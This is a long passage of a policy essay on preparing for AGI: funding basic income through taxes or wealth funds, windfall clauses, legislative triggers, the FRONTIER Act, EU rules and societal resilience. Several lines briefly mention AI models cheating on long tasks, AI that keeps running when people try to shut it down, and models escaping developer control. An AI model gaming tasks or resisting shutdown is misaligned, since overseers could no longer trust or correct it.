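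Of the four, only a job guarantee still gives everyone a job and a wage when AI can do all ten tasks. The survey's version offers at least $15 an hour to any adult who wants a job. If the work is worth $2 an hour on the market, the other $13 is a subsidy. Economists expect the guarantee to raise labor force participation by one or two percentage points, more than any other policy in the survey. But only 14% of them support it, compared with 57% of the public.

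The plan's proposed funding, a 0.5% sales tax, is much too small for full automation. A 0.7% tax would raise about $120 billion a year, according to another proposal in the survey, so a 0.5% tax would raise about $86 billion. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs $31,200 a year before benefits, so the tax would pay for fewer than 3 million jobs. Full automation would put far more people than that out of work.

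A ministry could therefore introduce wage insurance and retraining now, because they help in the milder cases, and design a larger job guarantee or income scheme to hold in reserve. It also needs a trigger for using the larger scheme. This might be two years in which experienced workers' pay falls across many exposed occupations while output rises, a pattern Korinek and Suh's model produces when automation outpaces investment. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger.

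## Planning how the wealth would be shared

If AGI did most of the work, an economy could produce far more than it does now while most people earned little from a job. The income would go mainly to whoever owned the AI and the computers it ran on. Governments collect most of their revenue out of people's pay, and that source would shrink just as they had to support many more people.

American governments collect about 25% of national output in tax, according to OECD figures cited in *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Karger and colleagues put the labour share at 55.5% in 2025.

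Suppose output is $30 trillion, slightly below the present American level, and wages bear an average tax of 30%. At today's labour share, this tax raises $5 trillion. If output then doubled but the labour share fell to 10%, the same tax would raise $1.8 trillion. The other $54 trillion would be income from capital, and an extra tax of about 6% on it would replace the lost revenue. There would be plenty of capital income to tax, but governments are not set up to tax it. Companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, and Korinek and Lockwood note that the tax on an investment made with borrowed money can be negative.

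Raising the tax on wages wouldn't help for long. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 43% of output at today's labour share and 9.5% at a labour share of 10%. Reaching that 9.5% takes a tax rate of 95%.

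### What $12,000 a year would cost

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount without conditions. Paying $12,000 a year to 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion, or roughly three-quarters of all federal revenue. Yet $12,000 is below the official poverty line for someone living alone, and a fifth of what a claims handler on $30 an hour earns in a year of full-time work.

The government could pay the $4.1 trillion a year out of taxes or out of the returns on a fund. At a return of 4% after inflation, the fund would need to hold $4.1 trillion / 0.04, or about $102 trillion, which is $300,000 per person.

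| | Output of $30 trillion | Output of $60 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 each, every year | 13.6% of output | 6.8% of output |
| Fund needed at a 4% return | 3.4 years of output | 1.7 years of output |
| Payment that costs 13.6% of output | $12,000 | $24,000 |

Growth makes the payment affordable only if the payment stays at $12,000. People who had lost their jobs would probably want it to rise as the country got richer, and then it would cost 13.6% of output indefinitely. The size of the fund needed depends heavily on its return. A fund earning 8% a year would need $51 trillion, and one earning 2% would need $204 trillion.

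### Taxing spending, capital or computers

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption for as long as people do most of it. Consumption is about two-thirds of US output, so a 20% tax on it, on top of existing taxes, would raise about $4 trillion, almost enough for the basic income. A person who spends $60,000 a year would pay $12,000 in tax and receive $12,000 in basic income. Anyone who spends less would receive more than they pay, so the poor would gain even though everyone faces the same rate.

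A consumption tax falls on wealth as well as wages, because the owner of an AI company pays it whenever he spends his fortune. It also leaves the return on investment unchanged. With a 20% tax, $120 buys $100 of goods today. Invested at 5%, the $120 grows to $126 in a year and buys $105 of goods, which is still a 5% return. A 40% tax on investment income would cut that return to 3%, and people would invest less.

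People can avoid a consumption tax by working for cash, shopping abroad, doing more for themselves at home, or passing off private purchases as business costs. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all present revenue through a consumption tax would require a rate of 37.5%. The basic income would add another 20 points. Since the damage from a tax rises roughly with the square of its rate, that increase would more than double it.

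AI company leaders mostly propose taxing capital instead. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* would shift taxes towards capital and gains from AI. Unlike a consumption tax, a tax on capital can reach a fortune that a billionaire never spends but can still use to influence newspapers and politicians. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this advantage.

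Economists on both sides would tax rents, meaning profits beyond what was needed to persuade investors to invest. If one company had the only AGI, much of its profit would be rent, and a high tax on that part wouldn't discourage anyone from building data centres. In practice, it is hard to tell rent from the reward for a big risk that paid off.

Taxes on computing can fall on investment or on consumption. A tax on chips or robots makes investment more expensive. A tax on the AI services that households buy, perhaps charged per token (the small chunk of text that models process), is a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the tax on services while people are still the consumers. They recommend the opposite for a more distant future in which AI systems own resources and use them for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss most of that economy, so governments would have to tax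 the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. On $100 trillion of AI capital, that would raise $4 trillion a year, about the cost of the basic income.

### A public wealth fund

Norway shows that a fund can reach the required size. The fund it set up for its oil revenue in 1990 is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* A 4% return would be over $15,000 per citizen a year. But Norway has fewer than six million people, and it spends the money on public services instead of sending cheques. Alaska's oil fund sends cheques of $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

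The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would start an American fund with AI shares. The largest AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan also includes money for housing and other public needs. If the shares returned only 4% after inflation, the cheques alone would slowly shrink the fund.

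Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed offering the government a smaller stake, 5% of OpenAI, and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. At the valuations behind Sanders's estimate, a tenth as many shares as he proposed would pay about $100 a year per person.

President Trump also likes the idea and said in June that "the public will become very rich". *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. The government has nevertheless been buying stakes in individual companies. Its holding in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The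 holding was still worth more than four times its cost, but people who relied on it for rent would have lost a third of their income.

Korinek and Lockwood find such a fund attractive as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares do badly but people still have jobs. If AI replaces workers, the shares should soar when people need the money. This works only if the fund holds shares in the companies that succeed, which is a reason to invest in many companies in many countries, as Norway does.

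A government that owns stakes in AI companies has a conflict of interest because it must also regulate them. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, comparing the government to a referee with a "personal stake in the teams". With AI, this conflict could be dangerous because delaying an unsafe model would reduce everyone's dividend. Sanders's bill gives the shares to an independent seven-member commission that could block companies' decisions. A fund without voting rights would avoid some of the conflict but give the public less control over the technology.

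### Promises to give away windfall profits

Companies could also commit themselves before they are rich. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract under which an AI company gives away part of its profits once they become enormous compared with the world economy:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
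| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, which is less than a tenth of its profit and about $49 each for ten billion people.

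The promise had a low expected cost when they proposed it. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, they estimated that cost at $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low cost makes the promise legal under American law, because courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could have expected at the time. They compare the promise with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when granted and later became worth over $5 billion.

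This argument weakens as AGI gets closer. At a 20% chance of the same profits, the expected cost is $13 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify to shareholders. Companies that sign can also evade the clause through creative accounting, or lose business to rivals that never signed. So far, voluntary giving has taken a more personal form. Amodei says all of Anthropic's co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). That could do a lot of good, but the founders choose who benefits, and people who lose their jobs have no claim to a share.

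O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a government tax on windfall profits might be better overall than a windfall clause. But they argue that a clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a majority in parliament, and that the money can go to people in other countries.

### Shares or computing time for everyone

A government could give people shares directly instead of holding the shares for them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's essay, proposes opening publicly supported investment accounts to more Americans and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. The Decoder reports that every child would get an account at birth.

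The accounts need much larger deposits to replace a wage. At a 4% return, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $2,000 by the age of 18, which yields $81 a year. To yield $12,000 a year by then, the first deposit would have to be $148,000. Planners would also have to decide whether people may sell their investments. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also keep people from using their own money in an emergency.

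Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of computing time to use, sell or give away. OpenAI's current proposal, a "Right to AI", promises affordable access and training, which are useful but provide no income. A tradable slice would be worth money only while computing stayed scarce. If the price of computing halved every two years, an allotment that sold for $12,000 this year would sell for $375 in ten years. Giving everyone a fixed fraction of all computing power, instead of a fixed number of hours, would partly offset the falling price, because the allotment would grow as companies built more data centres.

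### AGI in three years or in twenty

The designs differ most in how soon they can pay. Suppose each fund below earns 4%, reinvests everything until AGI arrives, and then pays out 4% a year:

| Design, started today | Yearly payment per person if AGI takes 3 years | If it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1% of today's output every year | $110 | $1,050 |
| AI companies hand over 5% of their shares | $90 | $180 |
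| AI companies hand over 50% of their shares | $930 | $1,800 |
| 20% consumption tax, no fund | About $12,000 | About $12,000 or more |

Saving $102 trillion in three years would take deposits of about $33 trillion a year, more than the country produces. Even over twenty years, it would take $3.4 trillion a year, nearly as much as the basic income itself costs. A full-size fund therefore makes sense only if a country comes into a windfall, as Norway did.

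Shares acquired before AGI could provide that windfall. If AGI made AI companies ten times as valuable, the 50% transfer would pay about $9,300 per person after three years. The shares would be far more expensive once everyone knew AGI had arrived, so timing matters more for a fund than for any other design. Anthropic lists wealth funds among the responses to its most severe scenario, unprecedented unemployment, and in an earlier list it also reserved them for the fastest-moving scenarios. That seems too late, since by then the government would have to pay the higher price.

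In the three-year case, the government would have to borrow to make the first payments. The United States already has a way to send the money. In 2020 it sent the first pandemic cheques within about three weeks of the law authorising them. The federal deficit that year was about 15% of output, and the basic income would add 13.6% of output to a deficit that is already large. A country could probably borrow on that scale for a year or two if lenders believed it would later tax the companies that had taken over the work.

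New taxes take longer to introduce. Weinzierl (2025) observes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that the great innovations in public finance, such as income tax and value added tax, each followed a major economic shift, sometimes belatedly. The United States has no national consumption tax, so it would have to create one, while most European countries could raise the rate of theirs. A finance ministry that doesn't know when AGI will arrive could draft the tax and the payment system now, and start a modest fund that would do little harm if AGI took decades.

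### Whether companies would invest less or leave

A company that faces a high tax on its profits can report them in another country, and a new company can start somewhere else. To discourage this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the United States has since won an exemption for its own companies, which include most of the leading AI developers. A consumption tax is harder to avoid because it is charged where the buyer is, so an American customer pays it whether the AI company is based in San Francisco or Singapore.

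A one-time seizure of half of a company's shares wouldn't discourage investments already made, but it could discourage new ones, because investors would no longer trust the government not to do it again. Korinek and Lockwood think this loss of trust is serious enough to make such taxes impractical. Investors who expected to lose half of their gains would back only projects that promised twice the usual return. Buying shares at the market price avoids this problem, though a government that already runs a deficit would have to borrow the money.

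Slower investment may also do less harm than it used to. Amodei argues that if AI makes rapid growth easy, the hard part will be sharing the gains, so countries can accept some inefficiency. Some people would welcome slower AI investment for safety reasons. But a finance ministry can't plan for the tax to slow growth while relying on that growth to fund the basic income.

### Who could stop the payments

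People who live on a government payment depend on whoever controls it. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, but most Alaskans also had wages. If nobody had wages, a government could threaten to withhold payments from a region that voted against it, and an authoritarian government could attach conditions to every payment.

The deeper worry is that people would lose the means to resist. They have leverage now because workers can strike and governments need healthy, educated taxpayers. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, neither companies nor governments would need most people's cooperation. Some oil states already resemble this, with rulers who live on royalties and answer to hardly anyone. Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" that is very hard to change.

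Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its experience suggests that people should secure their rights to income from AGI while they still have bargaining power, which favours individual accounts, constitutional protection and early ownership over a promise to legislate later. None of these is certain to hold against a government with an AI-run police force, but they make payments harder to cut, and any cut more visible, than if the payments were a line in an annual budget.

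### Whether cheap goods would be enough

If AGI makes almost everything cheap, redistribution might matter less, because a $12,000 payment would buy more. Suppose a person spends a third of the money on housing, and housing costs the same while everything else becomes 90% cheaper. The government could then provide the same standard of living for $4,800, with $4,000 for housing and $800 for the rest. That would cut the national bill to $1.6 trillion and the fund to about $41 trillion.

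But someone with no income can't pay $4,800 either. Better machines don't make land cheaper, and people who own AI shares may bid up its price. If housing doubled in price, the same basket would cost $8,800. Cheap goods therefore make the necessary payment smaller, but people would still need it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who expects that AI could automate 80% of jobs by 2030, cites abundance as a reason for change. If abundance removes the need for efficiency, he asks in Fortune (2026), "then why focus on efficiency?"

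### Countries without a leading AI company

Almost all these proposals would share the wealth within one country, usually the United States. Sanders defends his fund by arguing that AI draws on the knowledge and labour "of mankind", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'*. By that reasoning, a Nigerian novelist has as good a claim as an American one, but the cheques would go only to Americans. If the fund's $350 billion a year were shared among everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40 a year.

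A country with no AI company of its own can still tax the AI services its people buy. Other countries may resist such a tax. In 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A general sales tax that also covers local businesses is harder to attack as discriminatory. The bigger problem is that if AI replaces a country's call centres and software exporters, its people will have less to spend, and the tax will raise little.

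Such a country can also buy foreign shares. If a country of 50 million people invested $1 billion a year for twenty years at 4%, it would have about $30 billion, enough to pay each person $24 a year. Even if the shares rose tenfold, each person would get only about $240 a year. Richer countries can do much better, as Norway has.

International transfers would achieve more where incomes are lowest. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about 7% of world output, and in the poorest countries it would more than double many people's incomes. No government has offered anything close to this. The Windfall Clause could send money abroad without a treaty, but its best-known example comes to only $49 per person.

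Some countries have something to bargain with. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. They could ask for shares or guaranteed access to AI in return for continued supply, and they would get better terms before AGI arrives than once AGI no longer depends on their supply. Most poor countries have no such asset and would depend on agreements that richer governments chose to make.

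## Planning rules before the date is known

Legislators have to write rules for AI while forecasts of AGI still range over decades. They can do this without first picking a date by weighing the burden of preparing against the harm of being unprepared, and by considering how long each measure takes to put in place.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose suffering some harm unprepared is 20 times as bad as having to prepare for it. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than 1/20, or 5%. The two planners who pooled forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 22% and 32%, so both estimates seem well above that threshold.

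But the 5% threshold applies to the chance that the preparation is needed and works, which is lower than the chance of AGI. Suppose AGI would cause this particular harm in three cases out of ten, and the preparation would prevent it half the time. For the planner at 32%, the chance that the preparation helps is 0.32 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.8%, and for the planner at 22% it is 3.3%. Both are below 5%, so neither planner should pay for it.

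Planners can also wait for a warning and prepare then. Suppose there is a 30% chance of needing the preparation, and it still costs 1 after the warning. If the warning comes in time in three cases out of four, waiting costs 0.3 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20) = 1.7 on average, so it is better to pay 1 now. If the warning comes in time 95% of the time, waiting costs only 0.6. The break-even points are:

| Chance of needing the preparation | Waiting is cheaper if the warning comes in time in at least |
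|---|---|
| 5% | any share of cases |
| 10% | 53% of cases |
| 30% | 88% of cases |
| 50% | 95% of cases |

This leaves out false alarms, which make waiting less worthwhile. Even without them, a planner who thinks AGI is likely needs a very reliable warning for waiting to make sense.

### What to start now and what can wait

Some measures are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. These stay useful because they don't depend on how future AI works. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses "no regret" for investments that benefit a society today even if the new risk never appears.

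Other measures are useful only in some futures but take so long to prepare that planners have to start before they know whether they'll need them. Examples include technology for checking whether another country has paused AI development, and expanded unemployment insurance. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for signs of job losses before they pay out more, but warn that finding the money and building the systems takes years of legislative and administrative work.

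It often helps to prepare the slow parts of a measure now and put it into effect later. A parliament can give an official the power to suspend a dangerous model, and inspectors can practise using that power, years before any model is suspended. The suspension can wait for a trigger, provided the remaining steps take less time than the warning allows. For dangerous capabilities, the RAND review recommends planning for the earlier plausible dates.

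### Where this reasoning goes wrong

These figures are guesses. If the harm from being unprepared is 5 instead of 20, the break-even chance rises to 20%, and if it is 100, the chance falls to 1%. Someone who puts the harm at a million can justify any precaution with more than a one-in-a-million chance of working. Sarma and colleagues concede that the argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". The same argument can also justify rejecting nearly every rule, if someone expects AI to cure most diseases and so considers delay enormously harmful.

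One partial remedy is to fund all precautions from one fixed budget. A catastrophic estimate of the harm raises the value of every precaution, so it is no reason to fund one over another, and supporters have to show which precautions would prevent the harm.

Early rules can also lock in mistakes. Compliance costs can favour large companies over new ones, and limits on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Thresholds based on computing power become outdated especially quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If better algorithms keep halving the necessary compute every eight months, developers will be able to match a model just above that threshold this year with one well below it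 next year. To deal with this, Anthropic proposes reviewing its framework's thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Some early rules don't last, though. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC complained the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

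### Two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit any plan based on a late arrival of AGI if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. To turn either event into a rule, somebody has to settle who measures it, who decides that it has happened, and what follows.

METR is the obvious organisation to measure the software projects, but the wording leaves the date open by about two years. Suppose "several weeks" means 80 hours of work. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon in May was about 16 hours at 50% success and just over 3 hours at 80%. Extending the trend gives:

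| Success rate required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 80% | December 2027 | early 2029 |

If cheating counts as success, AI has already passed the threshold, because GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is then over 270 hours. AI could also pass the threshold unnoticed, since METR has few tasks long enough to detect the crossing.

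Only the companies have good records of how much of their research AI has automated, and the answer depends on what they count. In June, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI's share may therefore be over half if companies count lines of code, but probably not if they go by who chooses the research questions. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could keep a person nominally in charge of each project. Even if companies report honestly, a higher share may not mean faster progress, because they may need more automation just to maintain the present pace.

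Outside evaluators could check the companies' figures. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are not giving evaluators all the access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could easily game the risk reports that a law might require.

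A government evaluator has different weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would test every leading model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If it had too few staff to finish testing on time, a developer could release a dangerous model that the agency hadn't judged safe.

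### Who decides, and what follows

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to an AGI that its developer hadn't released. But the decision would rest with a political appointee, who could wait too long. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, but much of the damage may be done by then.

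Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", thresholds that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would therefore use indicators to structure regular reviews.

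The same history also supports something firmer than a review, because officials can hold a review and then do nothing. One compromise is to give the regulator a deadline, perhaps 60 days after independent evaluators report that AI has crossed the threshold, with a specified restriction taking effect if it hasn't decided by then. The regulator could still reject a false alarm, but it would have to do so openly.

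### Proposals to slow AI's work on its successors

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, would make some of these checks compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises its five proposals for a law:

- companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones;
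- outside evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's;
- companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

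A fixed wait slows a company proportionally more when it produces new models more often. If a generation takes four months, a 14-day wait adds about 11% to that time and a 90-day wait about 75%. If AI cut the cycle to one month, 14 days would add almost half, and 90 days would make each generation take four times as long. However good its AI became, a company could complete no more than four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or up to 26 with a 14-day wait. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the rule would mainly limit extreme acceleration.

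Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models.

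A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright, but its definition could also apply too early. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the AI down. If meeting one of these were enough, current models would arguably meet the definition already, because METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

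Companies could also slow down together without a law, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce that risk. Any agreement would also need a measure of progress. thezvi reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of real text. OpenAI measures perplexity on base models, before the training that teaches a model to reason, so this measure could miss much of the recent improvement.

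The proposals are changing quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and thought stricter rules might be needed later. Within six months he wanted a speed limit. A law based on his June proposal that took a year to pass would have been too weak, in his own view, before it took effect.

### What Congress might add

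Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that national legislation in the United States has largely stalled. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who opposes strict rules, could veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, a united Democratic Party would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

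The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but that support is uncertain. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

The original bill would have stopped states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under Trahan's version, state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. This matters when the date is uncertain, because states could not otherwise correct a national rule that turned out to be too weak. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying, "Three years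 is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies.

### Existing rules and three arrival dates

Suppose AGI arrives in the middle of 2027, 2033 or 2050, and nobody repeals or delays the rules already on the books. The position would be:

| Rule and starting date | 2027 | 2033 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
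| EU powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | In force | In force | In force, but 24 years old |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | In force for six months | In force | In force, but 23 years old |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet | In force | In force, but over 20 years old |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Not yet | In force for about five years | In force, but over 20 years old |
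| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary, under a later president | Probably forgotten |

If AGI arrives in 2027, the EU's powers would be the strongest on the list. The European Commission can demand information, test a general-purpose model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines. But these powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so they might not cover an AGI that an American company used only for its own research. New York's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Decoder groups it with the laws in California and Illinois as transparency measures. Under the White House accord, six technology companies promise internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce these promises. Unless Congress acts quickly, the American government would have no dedicated law for stopping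 a dangerous model.

By 2033, Illinois auditors would have several years of experience, and the EU's duties would cover AI used in hiring, lending and schools, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. These rules would help with ordinary harms from widespread use, but they are not designed for an AI that can do almost every job. The rules may also start late, since the EU has already postponed its duties for high-risk AI once.

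If AGI arrives in 2050, the difficulty would be keeping the rules up to date until then. Even if the compute needed for a given ability halved only once every three years, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ by 2050. That is far below the 10²⁵ at which the EU now presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so for 24 years, including periods when AI attracts little interest.

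### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports what foreign-policy specialists expect by 2035. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would match the pace of AI, and more than 80% expected fragmented rules. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding deal.

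More than 70% said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. They were predicting what will move governments, not recommending it, but governments will be left waiting for an accident if nobody agrees on a better trigger beforehand. An accident is hard to ignore, but it comes too late for the people it harms, and laws written in the following weeks may address only that accident.

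The experts split almost evenly over who will be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46% expected this ability to remain with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. If it spreads, some rules will be hard to apply. Placing inspectors inside five companies is feasible, but placing them inside hundreds of organisations around the world is not, and a compute threshold is little use if small models become dangerous. Regulation could also fail if only a few actors can build advanced AI, since 75% of the experts expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments, and the experts worried about companies capturing their regulators.

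These are opinions about politics from people who study foreign policy, and nobody has a track record of forecasting how governments respond to AGI. Still, government response is closer to their expertise than the date of AGI, and anyone whose plan relies on regulators keeping pace should explain why 95% of these experts are wrong.

### General resilience

If the rules are likely to be late and patchy, it makes sense to spend more on making society harder to damage. Hospitals can learn to work without their computers, laboratories can watch for new diseases, and software companies can fix security flaws faster. None of this requires defining AGI or forecasting its date, and it helps no matter how many companies can build the most advanced AI. The same measures also help against criminals using ordinary software and against natural pandemics.

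People who disagree about AGI can agree that resilience matters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, put it at the centre of their policy advice. Anthropic, which expects far more powerful AI within a year or two, includes in its framework investment in withstanding biological attacks and cyberattacks.

In December 2026, for example, after what thezvi describes as recent cryptographic advances, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks that would break older codes. The details were still unclear. An organisation that had already replaced its old encryption was better off, whatever the details turned out to be, than one that had waited for a clear threat and had to start a long job in a hurry.

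General resilience helps least in the AGI scenarios that worry people most. Better-defended hospitals would not help a government decide whether to shut down a model that its developer no longer controlled, and a vaccine stockpile would not replace lost wages. Ministries can also use "resilience" as a vague label for whatever they already wanted to buy. A sensible budget would fund general measures first and reserve AGI-specific spending for problems those measures can't solve, such as establishing legal authority to stop a model and finding reliable ways to verify a pause.
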